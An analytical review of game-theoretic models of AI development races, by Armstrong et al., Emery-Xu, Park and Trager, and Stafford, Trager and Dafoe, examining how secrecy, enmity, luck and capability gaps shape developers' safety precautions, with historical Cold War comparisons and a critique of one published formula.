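Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak developers take risks when information is private, and that the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more candidates. This is right if the threshold for weakness is fixed, but the threshold rises with the number of developers. The capability a developer needs before it takes full precautions, en − e + 1, goes from 1.5 with two developers to 3 with five. At µ = 4, the chance that the winner falls below this threshold increases from 14 to 24 percent. The risk is still lower with five developers than with two, because a winner below the threshold tends to be closer to it. With six, the higher threshold outweighs this effect, and the risk is higher than with two.

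The benefit is small in absolute terms. At an enmity of 0.5, five developers are safer than two only if µ is above about 3.8, where the risk with two is only 5 percent. At an enmity of 1, µ has to be above 7.3, where the risk with two is 2.5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting up teams except in very specific situations, and point out that the new teams would somehow have to forget each other's capabilities.

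### A lead that is known to be large

All these risks are averages over the leads that chance might produce. They are useful for choosing a policy on secrecy before anyone knows who is ahead, but can be a poor guide to a particular race. The table below shows how much care the leader takes in four races between two developers, with an enmity of 0.5 and a capability spread of 4.

| Capabilities | No information | Private | Public |
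|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 and 2.9 | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| 3.0 and 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 100% | 40% | 20% |

Public information is the most dangerous case on average at these values, yet it leads to full precautions in 77 percent of races. All of its risk comes from the other 23 percent, where the two developers learn that they are close. A leader that knows it is far ahead has no reason to skimp on precautions, which is why public information is safer than secrecy in the third race.

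A government that knew everyone's capabilities could not get the best of both cases by announcing only large leads if developers understood this policy. They would take silence as a sign of a close race and respond to it much as they would to an announcement.

### Secrecy as a safety policy

Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share information when µ and enmity are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher. They add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, which may be needed for an agreement.

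The model's formulas allow a rough comparison between the effects of secrecy and lower enmity. For two developers at µ = 2 and an enmity of 1, moving from public to private information lowers the risk from 42 to 33 percent. If capabilities stayed public and openness helped the developers halve their enmity, the risk would fall to 23 percent. Secrecy is therefore a poor choice if it prevents a large improvement in relations, even where it would reduce the risk if enmity stayed the same. The model can't show whether openness would bring such an improvement, because it fixes enmity before the race starts.

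The safest case, no information, may also be unattainable. Emery-Xu and colleagues regard it as a lower bound on what states would know, since a real state is likely to have some understanding of how to build the technology. They consider private information more realistic because states guard their capabilities closely. If they are right, no policy could achieve the zeros in the no-information column, and the remaining choice is between private and public information. Which of those is safer depends on µ and e.

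A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post that presents the 2013 paper, raised a different doubt about the claim that developers become more dangerous when they learn their own capability. Seeing how far their lab has got may convince its leaders that their current work could be catastrophic, and the lab may then invest much more in safety. In the model, a developer learns from its capability only how likely it is to win. It already knows exactly how much danger each missing precaution adds, so it can't be alarmed by its own progress. This is a good objection to the step from no information to private information, but it has less force against the step from private to public information, as the commenter recognised, because a lab learns less about the danger of its own system from a rival's capability than from its own.

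Emery-Xu and colleagues look for these patterns in Cold War history. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its missiles quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information, in which a state that believed it was behind took a risky path. They suggest that the United States might not have taken that path if the Soviet leadership had backed up its claims, because states that know they are far behind are often willing to develop safely. They use Sputnik as an example of a close race with public information. The Soviet launch in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to prioritize a satellite program he had not been hurrying, and the first American satellite followed four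 months later.

The missile example fits the model only loosely because the United States was mistaken about its position, whereas developers in the model know their own capability and the correct odds for everyone else's. Both examples show that beliefs about a rival can change the pace of a race. They are weaker evidence that anyone neglected precautions, and they can't establish whether secrecy or openness is safer on average.

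"Openness" can also mean things that the model doesn't vary. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats openness about capabilities separately from the release of scientific ideas and source code. Sharing code makes developers more alike, so it tends to shrink the lead. Revealing capabilities lets everyone see the lead without changing it. Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, describes the effect of revealing capabilities as mixed. It helps society oversee AI and prepare for it, and it risks making the race worse only "in some models". This view is more cautious than the 2013 abstract and closer to what the formulas support. He sees openness about safety techniques as clearly good, provided that it doesn't reveal too much else.

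Developers can also reveal their position unintentionally. In Ding's (2026) model from *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, a competitor can infer from a lab's public warning about a dangerous capability that the lab has made progress, and may speed up in response.

All the comparisons between private and public information in the 2013 model depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when luck affects the outcome enough, public information becomes safer than private information even at high enmity.

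## How luck changes the result in the Emery-Xu, Park and Trager model

In the 2013 model, the developer with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Real research involves more luck. In an Effective Altruism Forum summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager give an example from the race for the atomic bomb. Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons, but Soviet scientists, who were behind, had already discovered that it would work but failed to apply it. The 2023 model by Emery-Xu and colleagues keeps the 2013 set-up for two developers but changes the rule that decides who wins.

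### A likely win instead of a certain one

Let k be a developer's score, its capability minus its safety level, and let k′ be its rival's score. The developer wins with probability

exp(mk)/(exp(mk) + exp(mk′)),

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. Only the difference between the scores matters. At m = 0 each developer wins half the time whatever it does. A developer whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 62 percent at m = 5, 73 percent at m = 10 and 99 percent at m = 50.

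Decisiveness depends on how well developers understand the path to the technology. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft, suggests that a race would be decisive if scaling up known algorithms were enough to produce transformative AI, because an advantage in computing power would predictably lead to progress. The race would be less decisive if success required an algorithm that nobody had found yet.

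To see what this does to precautions, suppose a developer with a winning chance of P cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by mP(1 − P)ε. Each extra win is worth s − (1 − e)s′, where s′ is the rival's safety level and e is enmity. The cost comes from the races it would have won anyway, a fraction P of the total, in which the chance of disaster rises by ε. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

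s − (1 − e)s′ = 1/(m(1 − P)).

Two developers that know they are level each win half the time and choose the same safety level, which gives

s = 2/(me), or 1 if m is at most 2/e.

At an enmity of 0.8, the teams take half of the possible precautions at m = 5 and all of them at m = 2.5 or below. In the 2013 model they take none. When luck affects the result, a small cut in precautions only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer this as a reason why leading AI labs that publish their results still invest in safety, contrary to the 2013 model's prediction. Pressure from customers or regulators could have the same effect, so the labs' behavior is weak evidence for the model.

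The result approaches the 2013 rule as m goes to infinity. The leader then wins almost every time, and the laggard's version of the condition above reduces to s′ = (1 − e)s. The two scores also converge, because a leader with a clearly higher score could add precautions with almost no reduction in its chance of winning. The leader's safety level therefore exceeds the laggard's by the lead, so s′ = s − Δ. Setting the two expressions for s′ equal gives s = Δ/e.

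### Luck helps in close races and hurts in lopsided ones

The table solves these conditions for two developers with public information and an enmity of 0.8.

| Lead | Leader's safety, m = 5 | Leader's safety, m → ∞ | Disaster risk, m = 5 | Disaster risk, m = 10 | Disaster risk, m → ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 12.5% | 49% | 74% | 87.5% |
| 0.4 | 69% | 50% | 39% | 56% | 50% |
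| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 18% | 0% |

A larger lead still makes the leader more careful and the race safer, but the effect is smaller. Going from no lead to a lead of 0.8 lowers the risk by 38 percentage points at m = 5, compared with 100 in the 2013 model.

Luck makes the race much safer when the developers are close, but when they are far apart it adds the danger that the laggard might win, which the 2013 model rules out. At a lead of 0.8 and m = 5, the leader takes every precaution, while the laggard takes only 46 percent of them and wins 22 percent of the time. All of the remaining risk comes from the laggard's wins. At a lead of 0.4, the two effects make an intermediate amount of luck the most dangerous in the table, with a risk of 56 percent at m = 10.

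Emery-Xu and colleagues plot the same effect by fixing one state's capability at 0.5 and varying the other's. With public information, the winner's expected safety dips sharply where the two capabilities are equal. At an enmity of 1 and infinite decisiveness, it is zero at that point and 50 percent at a capability gap of 0.5. When decisiveness (m) is 5, the dip is much shallower, with safety at 40 percent when capabilities are equal and 53 percent at a gap of 0.5.

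Luck has a similar effect when states can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues use the same win function, with an uncertainty parameter in place of 1/m, and find that moderate uncertainty widens the range of conditions in which a pause is rational. Their winner-takes-all example has luck equivalent to m = 10. In that example, a state level with its rival pauses only if a disaster would do at least 1.6 times as much harm as a safe win does good. With more luck, at m = 5, that threshold falls to about 0.8. At a lead of 0.1 it falls only from 0.4 to 0.3, so luck again matters most when the states are nearly level.

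### Decisiveness and average risk

Averaged over all possible capabilities, risk mostly rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that it always rises in their no-information and private-information solutions, unless it is already zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher as m approaches infinity than as m approaches zero. Their simulations show a steep rise, then a slight fall once m passes about 20. Judging by the table above, the fall probably occurs because careless laggards win lopsided races less often as decisiveness increases.

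They also prove that having no information is never riskier than having private information, as in the 2013 model.

Armstrong and colleagues found that public information is more dangerous than private information when enmity and the capability spread are high. The best-known finding of Emery-Xu and colleagues is that this holds only when decisiveness is also high. In their main example, with µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer below m = 6 and more dangerous above it.

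Emery-Xu, Park and Trager explain the switch by how quickly developers respond to luck. With public information, developers that know they are close add precautions rapidly as m falls, because cutting precautions no longer wins the race. With private information, weak developers never learn that they are too far behind to win, so they keep taking risks in the hope that their rival is weak too.

This table shows the size of the difference. The 2022 draft gives average safety at m = 4 and m = 7, and the other figures follow from the published formula for no information and from the closed forms of the 2013 model.

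| Decisiveness | No information | Private, as published | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 4 | 0% | 36.1% | 31.2% |
| m = 7 | 7.2% | 44.5% | 47.0% |
| m → ∞ | 20.0% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Public information is safer by about 5 percentage points at m = 4 and riskier by 2.5 points at m = 7, and the difference disappears as m grows further. The draft lists enmity as 0.2 beside its figures, but the model's equations reproduce those figures when enmity is 0.9.

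The two risks meet at 49.5 percent because of the capability spread in the example. In the 2013 model, at an enmity above about 0.6, public information becomes the riskier of the two once

µ > e/(1 − ((1 − e)/(1 + e))^(1/3)).

At an enmity of 0.9, this threshold is 1.44. The main example is almost exactly at the point where the two cases rank equally in the 2013 model, so a small change in the formulas or parameters can determine which one ranks higher.

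Both the draft and the journal version of the paper mistakenly print the condition with a cube instead of a square. With the cube, the threshold at an enmity of 0.9 would be 2.84, and public information would be clearly safer in the main example at infinite decisiveness. The corrected condition applies only when µ is at least 1 + e, and at this enmity every such µ satisfies it.

### A problem with the private-information formula

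A more serious difficulty affects the switch itself. According to the paper, a developer with private information and capability x chooses the safety level

s(x) = (the integral of F(c)ᵉ from −∞ to x)/F(x)ᵉ, up to a maximum of 1,

where F is the distribution of a rival's capability after adding luck. This formula fails a simple check. If the capability spread is almost zero, all developers have practically the same capability, and it can't matter who knows it. All three information cases should then give s = 2/(me). The formulas for no information and public information do. At an enmity of 1, however, the private-information formula gives 1.39/m instead of 2/m, so it understates safety by about 30 percent.

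The cause appears to be a step in the draft's proof. In the model, luck affects the race after both developers have chosen their precautions. The proof adds luck to the rival's capability first and then treats the rival's precautions as a response to the total, as if the rival knew its luck in advance. This makes no difference at infinite decisiveness, where there is no luck, but it does at the moderate values of decisiveness where the paper finds the switch.

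Solving the model numerically with luck placed correctly changes the ranking of private and public information. In the main example, the risk with private information is about 23 percent at m = 4 and about 37 percent at m = 7, compared with 31 and 47 percent with public information. Private information is then safer at both values, and by a wider margin than in the published results. A strong developer that can't see its rival takes most or all precautions even when the rival is close, whereas with public information it would cut them.

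This is one set of parameters, but the pattern may be general. When differences in capability matter little compared with luck, an approximation of the equilibrium shows that private information is slightly safer than public information at any level of enmity, provided that developers take less than full precautions. The published conclusion is the opposite, that luck makes openness safer than secrecy, and it should not carry much weight until someone has re-derived the private-information case. The effects of the lead described above are unaffected, because the results for public information don't depend on the faulty formula.

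### When the loser's precautions also count

The 2013 model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by making overall safety a weighted average,

γ × (the winner's safety) + (1 − γ) × (the loser's safety),

where γ runs from 1, as in the original model, down to 0.5, where the two count equally. They motivate it with tests that states carry out along the way. In December 1957, for example, the United States attempted a satellite launch that failed, two months before it succeeded. If each attempt carries some danger, the eventual loser's attempts count as well.

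With no information, this change multiplies the safety level by γ + (1 − γ)(1 − e). In the main example at infinite decisiveness, developers take 80 percent of the possible precautions when only the winner's precautions count, but 44 percent when both developers' count equally, which raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent.

Developers become less careful because some of the benefit of their precautions now comes only if the rival wins, an outcome they value little when enmity is high. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager call this a public-good effect, since each side leaves some of the work to the other. When developers know their capabilities, a separate selection effect raises the risk further, because the loser tends to be the weaker developer, which usually takes fewer precautions. A weak developer also has a new reason to be careful, because its precautions matter even if it loses. According to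 the paper, the incentive to shirk outweighs this, and in its simulations with public information, risk rises steadily as γ falls from 1 to 0.5.

The weighted average includes the loser's precautions and reflects the weaker incentive to take care, but it leaves out the added danger of having a second system. If both developers take half of the possible precautions, overall safety is 50 percent whatever the value of γ. If each finished its own AI and the two could fail independently, the chance of avoiding disaster would be only 25 percent.

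### Enmity and the cost of a disaster

Higher enmity never makes developers more careful in any of the three information cases, and its effect is stronger when the race is more decisive. A highly decisive race can therefore be dangerous even between fairly friendly developers. For two level developers, the formula for precautions is 2/(me). At m = 5, they take every precaution up to an enmity of 0.4. At m = 20, they do so only up to an enmity of 0.1, and at 0.4 they take just a quarter of the possible precautions.

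Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish two sources of enmity. States may already be rivals, or the technology may be so powerful that losing to almost anyone would be damaging. They argue that the United States would not have accepted the same risks in developing the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. By the same reasoning, even bitter enemies should cut few corners in a race for a slightly better fighter jet, because the loser gives up little.

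Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster. On average, races become safer, or at least no more dangerous, as the harm from a disaster rises. A state that minds disaster less takes fewer precautions. Its rival then cuts its own, because the careless state's victory is less likely to be safe, which makes losing to it worse. To apply this to political systems, they assume that democracies care more about avoiding disaster than autocracies do. Their evidence is that democracies try harder to limit military casualties, which are quite different from accidents with a new technology. The mathematical result doesn't depend on this assumption and applies to any two developers with different attitudes to disaster.

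### Four historical races

Emery-Xu and colleagues use four cases to illustrate how information and the size of the gap combine. Their predictions are about the state that is behind, or believes it is.

| Case | Information | Gap to a capable leader | Predicted risk-taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet missile race | Private | Large | High |
| Space race | Public | Small | High |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty | Public | Large | Low |
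| South African nuclear programme | Private | Small | Low |

The first two cases are the American responses to exaggerated estimates of Soviet missiles and to Sputnik. The United States kept building missiles after it learned in 1961 that it was ahead, and its arsenal grew from 40 missiles that year to more than 1,000 by 1965. A mistaken belief that it was behind can't explain this later growth.

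The non-proliferation treaty illustrates the case of a large gap between competitors that everyone can see. Most countries without nuclear weapons, including technically capable ones such as Argentina and Brazil, have chosen not to race for them. The authors think this is because competing from so far behind is futile, and that North Korea is an exception because of high enmity. But the treaty also changes what states gain from restraint. Stafford and Trager (2022) describe its basic bargain as civilian nuclear technology in return for a commitment not to pursue weapons. States that build weapons anyway risk international retaliation. Either the offer of technology or the risk of retaliation could keep a country out of the race even if it thought it could catch up.

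South Africa developed nuclear weapons in secret from 1971. It assembled its first in 1979, had built five more by 1990, and then dismantled them. The United States was suspicious enough to stop exporting nuclear fuel to it, but no rival started a programme in response. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager present this as a case in which secrecy prevented a race between states that were close in capability. However, the gap does not seem small, since the superpowers had been building nuclear weapons for decades. South Africa also had few neighbours that could have raced against it, even if they had known about its programme.

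These cases illustrate the model but do not test it. The paper uses one example for each combination, with no selection rule that might have excluded a favourable case or included an awkward one. Nobody measured enmity, decisiveness or the capability spread, so any case that did not fit could be explained by one of them, as with North Korea. The outcomes also mostly concern whether a state raced and how fast, while the model predicts how much safety it gives up. A test would need a larger set of races, selected in advance, with separate measures of speed and safety.

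The paper's illustration of decisiveness, the development of the atomic bomb, has similar limits. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments could forecast the remaining work with some confidence, and spending and secrecy increased. Growing certainty may have made the race more intense, as the model predicts, but the United States had also entered the war by then. In 1945 the United States went ahead with the first nuclear test although Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, but scientists had investigated this fear and concluded that such a disaster was improbable.

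### What the authors advise on disclosure

While the path to a technology is uncertain, Emery-Xu and colleagues favour making developers' capabilities public, so that weak developers see that cutting corners is pointless. Once the path is well understood or the race is nearly over, they favour secrecy, so that close rivals don't discover how close they are. For AI, they suggest concealing performance if scaling up known methods looks sufficient.

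The advice to publish early depends on the doubtful private-information formula. In the recalculated example, secrecy is also safer at moderate decisiveness, and by a larger margin. The case for openness needs a different basis, such as low enmity combined with high decisiveness, or the trust that openness can build.

Other parts of the advice are better supported. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against exaggerating how fast or certain progress is. Developers act on their beliefs about decisiveness, so two level developers that think m is 10 when it is 5 will take half as many precautions. They also suggest identifying laggards with little chance of winning and offering them technology or other benefits to stay out. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a dynamic model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a laggard that isn't very capable holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches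 up, which gives some reason to treat such laggards separately.

If developers that lose the race can also cause disasters, Emery-Xu and colleagues would shift attention to the more capable developers, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader so that it has less reason to neglect safety. They call all their conclusions tentative and caution against relying heavily on any single model, including their own.

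Another limitation is that developers in the model can't choose what to reveal. In Ding's model, a lab with verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability can choose whether to publish it. Publishing lets others defend themselves but may prompt a rival to speed up. Labs with a valuable lead that a rival could still overtake lose most if that happens, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced labs with such evidence publish it, compared with 28 percent of less advanced ones. If the lead were too large to overtake, the same news would discourage the rival, so the lab would have an incentive to publish.

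Ding also finds that a confidential channel to defenders can help. In the example, adding one raises the share of advanced labs that report the danger, publicly or confidentially, from 18 to 31 percent. The chance that a public warning makes the rival accelerate falls from 61 to 8 percent. A government could therefore ask labs for evidence of danger without asking them to announce their position in the race. The comparison between private and public information leaves out this option.

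## Why a developer that is behind may take the greater risk

In the 2013 model, where a larger lead means more safety, the laggard chooses its precautions once and cannot wait until it knows more. Real developers can wait, and in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues give two states that option. They find that a hostile laggard with a moderately capable technology can make a race very dangerous, and that the danger can fall if the laggard catches up.

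### Deploying now or waiting to learn

Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see. In every period, it either waits or deploys a version of the technology no more powerful than its knowledge allows. If the race continues, each state below level 3 moves up a level with probability α. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology, so it can deploy without risk of disaster or failure.

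A state that deploys a version below level 3 may win, cause a disaster that harms both sides, or fail harmlessly and leave the race open. A level 1 version has probability 1 − σ₁ of ending the race, through either a win or a disaster, and a level 2 version has a higher probability, 1 − σ₂. The chance of disaster depends on how well the state understands what it deploys. It is δ₀ if the state deploys the most powerful version it can build (full deployment) and a smaller δ₁ if it deploys a version one level lower (cautious deployment).

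President Eisenhower faced a similar trade-off when he let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons without asking him first. This made it more likely that they could stop a Soviet invasion, and also that someone would start a nuclear war by mistake.

One of the paper's examples sets δ₀ at 11 percent, δ₁ at 1 percent, 1 − σ₂ at 25 percent and α at 1 percent. With 1 − σ₁ at 14 percent, a single attempt has these odds:

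| Knowledge | Version deployed | Win | Disaster | Race continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Level 1 (full) | 3% | 11% | 86% |
| Level 2 | Level 1 (cautious) | 13% | 1% | 86% |
| Level 2 | Level 2 (full) | 14% | 11% | 75% |

A state that waits until it reaches level 2 can deploy the same level 1 version with a tenth of the disaster risk and four times the chance of winning. The only drawback of waiting is that the rival may end the race first. How much that matters depends on enmity, e. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and both get −1 after a disaster. These are the 2013 payoffs shifted down by 1. Stafford and colleagues assume that e is below 1, so a disaster is always worse than losing.

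### When a gap is riskier than a tie

The paper's second proposition compares two starting points. In the gap, the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1. In the tie, the laggard has caught up and both are at level 2. Which is riskier depends on e(1 − σ₁), the enmity multiplied by the chance that a level 1 version ends the race:

- If e(1 − σ₁) is at most 2δ₁, neither carries any risk.
- If it is above 2δ₁ but no higher than a threshold τ, the tie is riskier.
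- If it is above τ, the gap is riskier.

Stafford and colleagues prove this when δ₁ is low enough, δ₀ is intermediate, and the pace of discovery α is either low enough or high enough.

The lower threshold comes from the tie. If both states wait, one of them eventually reaches level 3 and wins safely. Each expects to lose half the time, for a payoff of −e/2. A state that deploys cautiously instead has a probability of 1 − σ₁ of ending the race at once and escaping that expected loss, at the price of a disaster risk of δ₁. Deploying therefore pays if

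(1 − σ₁) × e/2 > δ₁, or e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁.

The upper threshold is the point at which the laggard starts to gamble. Suppose the leader is deploying cautiously, and discoveries are so rare that one of the two will almost certainly end the race before either learns more. Both would be using level 1 versions, which are equally likely to end it. In the example, if the laggard's attempt ends the race, the result is a disaster 79 percent of the time. If the leader's attempt ends it, the result is a disaster only 7 percent of the time, but otherwise the laggard has lost. The laggard prefers to deploy if

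δ₀ < δ₁ + e(1 − σ₁ − δ₁).

When δ₁ is small, this is close to e(1 − σ₁) > δ₀. In the example τ is about 0.11, which corresponds to an enmity of about 0.79. Solving the model at four levels of enmity gives these results:

| Enmity | e(1 − σ₁) | Behavior while there is a gap | Disaster risk from a gap | Disaster risk from a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | Both wait | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.021 | Both wait | 3.4% | 6.8% |
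| 0.5 | 0.070 | Leader deploys cautiously, laggard waits | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.126 | Leader deploys cautiously, laggard deploys fully | 41% | 6.8% |

At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard's attempt is nearly four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. The laggard tries anyway because it would probably lose if it waited, and losing is almost as bad for it as a disaster. The attempt raises the laggard's expected payoff only from −0.88 to −0.84 and lowers the leader's from −0.09 to −0.51.

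Catching up changes the disaster risk much more above τ than below it. Above τ, it cuts the risk from 41 to 7 percent. Below τ, the tie is riskier, but by less than a percentage point over most of the range. The tie is about twice as risky only between enmities of 0.14 and 0.16, where the leader also waits until its rival catches up.

Stafford and colleagues compare a capable laggard to a runner who is slightly behind late in a race and can win only by cheating. Runners who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, so they have little reason to risk being caught, and those far behind give up. In the model, a hopeless laggard is a developer whose level 1 technology rarely works. It stays out of the race however hostile it is, but starts to take risks as its technology improves.

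When a laggard catches up, the gap closes and the laggard also knows more than it did before. In the example with an enmity of 0.9, two states tied at level 1 face a disaster risk of about 41 percent even if both wait at first, because one of them will probably reach level 2 alone and leave the other behind. If each expects the other to deploy immediately, both do, and the risk is 77 percent. The reduction in risk therefore comes from the laggard's better understanding of the technology, and would not occur if the leader merely lost its advantage.

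Roussel and colleagues find close races more dangerous because the states in their model choose once and learn nothing along the way, so being level only makes cutting corners more likely to succeed. With a larger gap, their model has a region they call Subversion, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, as a hostile laggard might in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. People seem to react similarly, since participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tended to choose unsafe development more often when they were behind, though this finding was exploratory.

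### Why the leader may deploy early

A leader that expects the laggard to gamble has a new reason to act, because winning first prevents the laggard from causing a disaster. In the example with an enmity of 0.9, the disaster risk would be 70 percent if the leader waited through the gap while the laggard kept deploying. The leader's cautious attempts reduce that risk to 41 percent.

Sometimes the leader responds with its most powerful version. When two states deploy in the same period, the one with the more powerful version gets the first attempt, and the other gets an attempt only if the first fails harmlessly. In another of the paper's examples, the technology is far more likely to work, with a level 1 version ending the race half the time and a level 2 version 95 percent of the time. Cautious deployment has a 5 percent risk of disaster, and each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up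 a level each period. Suppose enmity is 0.6 and full deployment has a 25 percent risk of disaster.

If the laggard stayed out, the leader would deploy cautiously, and the total disaster risk would be about 10 percent. But the laggard prefers to deploy, so the leader deploys fully, and the total risk is 27 percent. The laggard's willingness to deploy therefore adds about 17 percentage points, even though it hardly ever gets a turn. Most of the increase comes from the leader's own attempts, which account for about 25 of the 27 points.

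Once the laggard has decided to deploy, the leader's response doesn't increase the risk. If the leader stuck to its cautious version, the total risk would be 28 percent, because the laggard would act more often. The leader deploys fully because it then wins far more often at about the same risk. Holding the leader back would do little for safety in this case, while keeping the laggard out would remove more than half of the risk.

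### How a safer technology can make the race more dangerous

Reducing δ₀, the risk of full deployment, makes each attempt safer. But it may also lead a state to deploy a version it would otherwise have held back. This effect, called risk compensation, can outweigh the direct benefit.

Stafford and colleagues illustrate this with the same example at an enmity of 0.3. If full deployment has a disaster risk above about 20 percent, both states wait while one is ahead and deploy cautiously if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, the laggard still waits but the leader deploys cautiously, and both deploy fully once they are tied. Below about 17 percent, both deploy fully from the start.

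The table gives the total disaster risk, calculated by solving the model, for a race that starts with a gap. Lower rows represent safer technology.

| Disaster risk of one full deployment | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.7% | 8.1% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

At an enmity of 0.3, reducing the risk of full deployment from 25 to 16 percent makes the race more than four times as dangerous. Further improvements lower the total risk, but never to its original level. Even if full deployment became as safe as cautious deployment, at 5 percent, the total risk would be 5.3 percent, compared with 3.7 percent when the technology was too dangerous to use. This result assumes that the risk of cautious deployment stays fixed. Stafford and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers might sometimes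 do more good by making a less powerful version safer, so that states use it instead.

At an enmity of 0.6, the states tolerate more risk, and both deploy fully when δ₀ is below about 30 percent. Lowering δ₀ from 40 to 25 percent more than triples the total risk, but lowering it from 40 to 6 percent reduces the total risk. From 25 percent, any reduction helps, because the states already deploy their most powerful versions and cannot respond by taking more risk. Safety research is thus more likely to backfire between states that are only mildly hostile, since they still have some caution to give up.

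Near 20 percent, the leader switches from cautious deployment to waiting as full deployment becomes riskier, even though the risk of cautious deployment hasn't changed. If full deployment is risky enough, the leader expects both states to be careful once they are tied, so it has less to fear from letting the laggard catch up.

The paper uses autonomous weapons as an example. Major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by mistake. A partial improvement might convince governments that the weapons were safe enough to field, even though substantial risks remained. In such cases, the paper proposes that researchers sometimes delay sharing their results until they can reduce the risk by a lot.

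That advice makes sense only if there is a strong reason to expect a reversal. Modeling Cooperation, which uses a closely related model, considers a reversal very unlikely in practice. One probable reason the two models differ is that the states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can choose among only a few versions. A small improvement can therefore make a state jump from a disaster risk of 5 percent to 16 percent, whereas a developer with a continuous choice would usually move by less. The reversal is possible for technologies that governments either field or don't, but the size of the jumps in the table should not be taken literally.

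Safety measures that apply only to the leader can also increase the overall risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, simulates a leader and a racing follower that starts six months behind and learns about safety half as fast. When both run at full speed, the probability of a global catastrophe is 80 percent under the assumed inputs. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises it to 97 percent. The leader becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe, but it slows down late, when both systems are highly capable, and the follower's contribution rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Requiring the leader to move computing power from customers to safety research leaves its speed unchanged and lowers the global probability to 57 percent. In Gan's model, the danger rises because the leader's slowdown gives the follower time, while in the earlier model it rises because the states decide to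 take more risk.

### How far these results extend

Several equilibria can exist for the same parameter values, and Stafford and colleagues always report the one with the lowest disaster risk, so their results are best cases. Two states might each be willing to hold back only if the other does, and mistrust could lead them to a worse equilibrium. The difference between the best and worst cases is largest when the incentive to cut corners is moderate, because each state's choice then depends most on what it expects the other to do. The analysis also leaves out strategies in which states punish each other for past behavior, which could support more restraint.

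Knowledge comes in whole levels in the model, so Stafford and colleagues can compare a gap only with an exact tie. They think states may become more careful as the gap shrinks, and they don't claim that restraint requires a tie.

They check three other assumptions:

- **Private risk.** If a disaster harms only the state that causes it, the leader no longer has to pre-empt one by its rival. Both propositions still hold, because each state still wants to win.
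- **No safe level.** If level 3 carries the same risks as the lower levels, the states have less reason to wait. When enmity is high and level 1 technology works well, a gap of two levels is more dangerous than either a gap of one or a tie.
- **Three states.** One leader with two laggards is safest when enmity or the performance of level 1 technology is fairly low. A three-way tie at level 2 is safest when both are high. In between, two leaders and one laggard can be the safest combination.

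The last result gives no simple rule about extra competitors, since it compares different positions of the same three states.

States in the model make no effort to speed up their research, and they never leave the race for good. Stafford and colleagues expect that if a large enough lead could end a race, states would cut the most corners on safety just before that point, when a little more speed might keep the laggard in the race or let the leader force it out. The period before a decisive lead would then be dangerous even if the lead itself were safe.

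Third countries could in principle lower the risk either by helping a reckless laggard catch up or by helping the leader move so far ahead that the laggard gives up. Choosing between these policies requires knowing how hostile the laggard is and how well its technology works. The wrong choice could raise the risk, since helping a laggard that had been too weak to compete could lead it to compete recklessly. The paper favors reducing enmity, which in its results never raises the lowest achievable disaster risk.

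### A pact that keeps the laggard out

A laggard that agrees not to compete has no reason to gamble. *The IAEA Solution*, a companion working paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), examines when a leader could secure such an agreement by sharing technology, with no outside authority to enforce it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons.

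Two states accumulate ordinary AI discoveries, and the leader starts G discoveries ahead. A state that does research pays a cost each period and may make a discovery. It may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery that extends the frontier may be transformative AI, which gives the state that reaches it first a lasting benefit and does lasting harm to the other. A state also gets the full benefit of an ordinary discovery that only it has, and half the benefit of one that both have.

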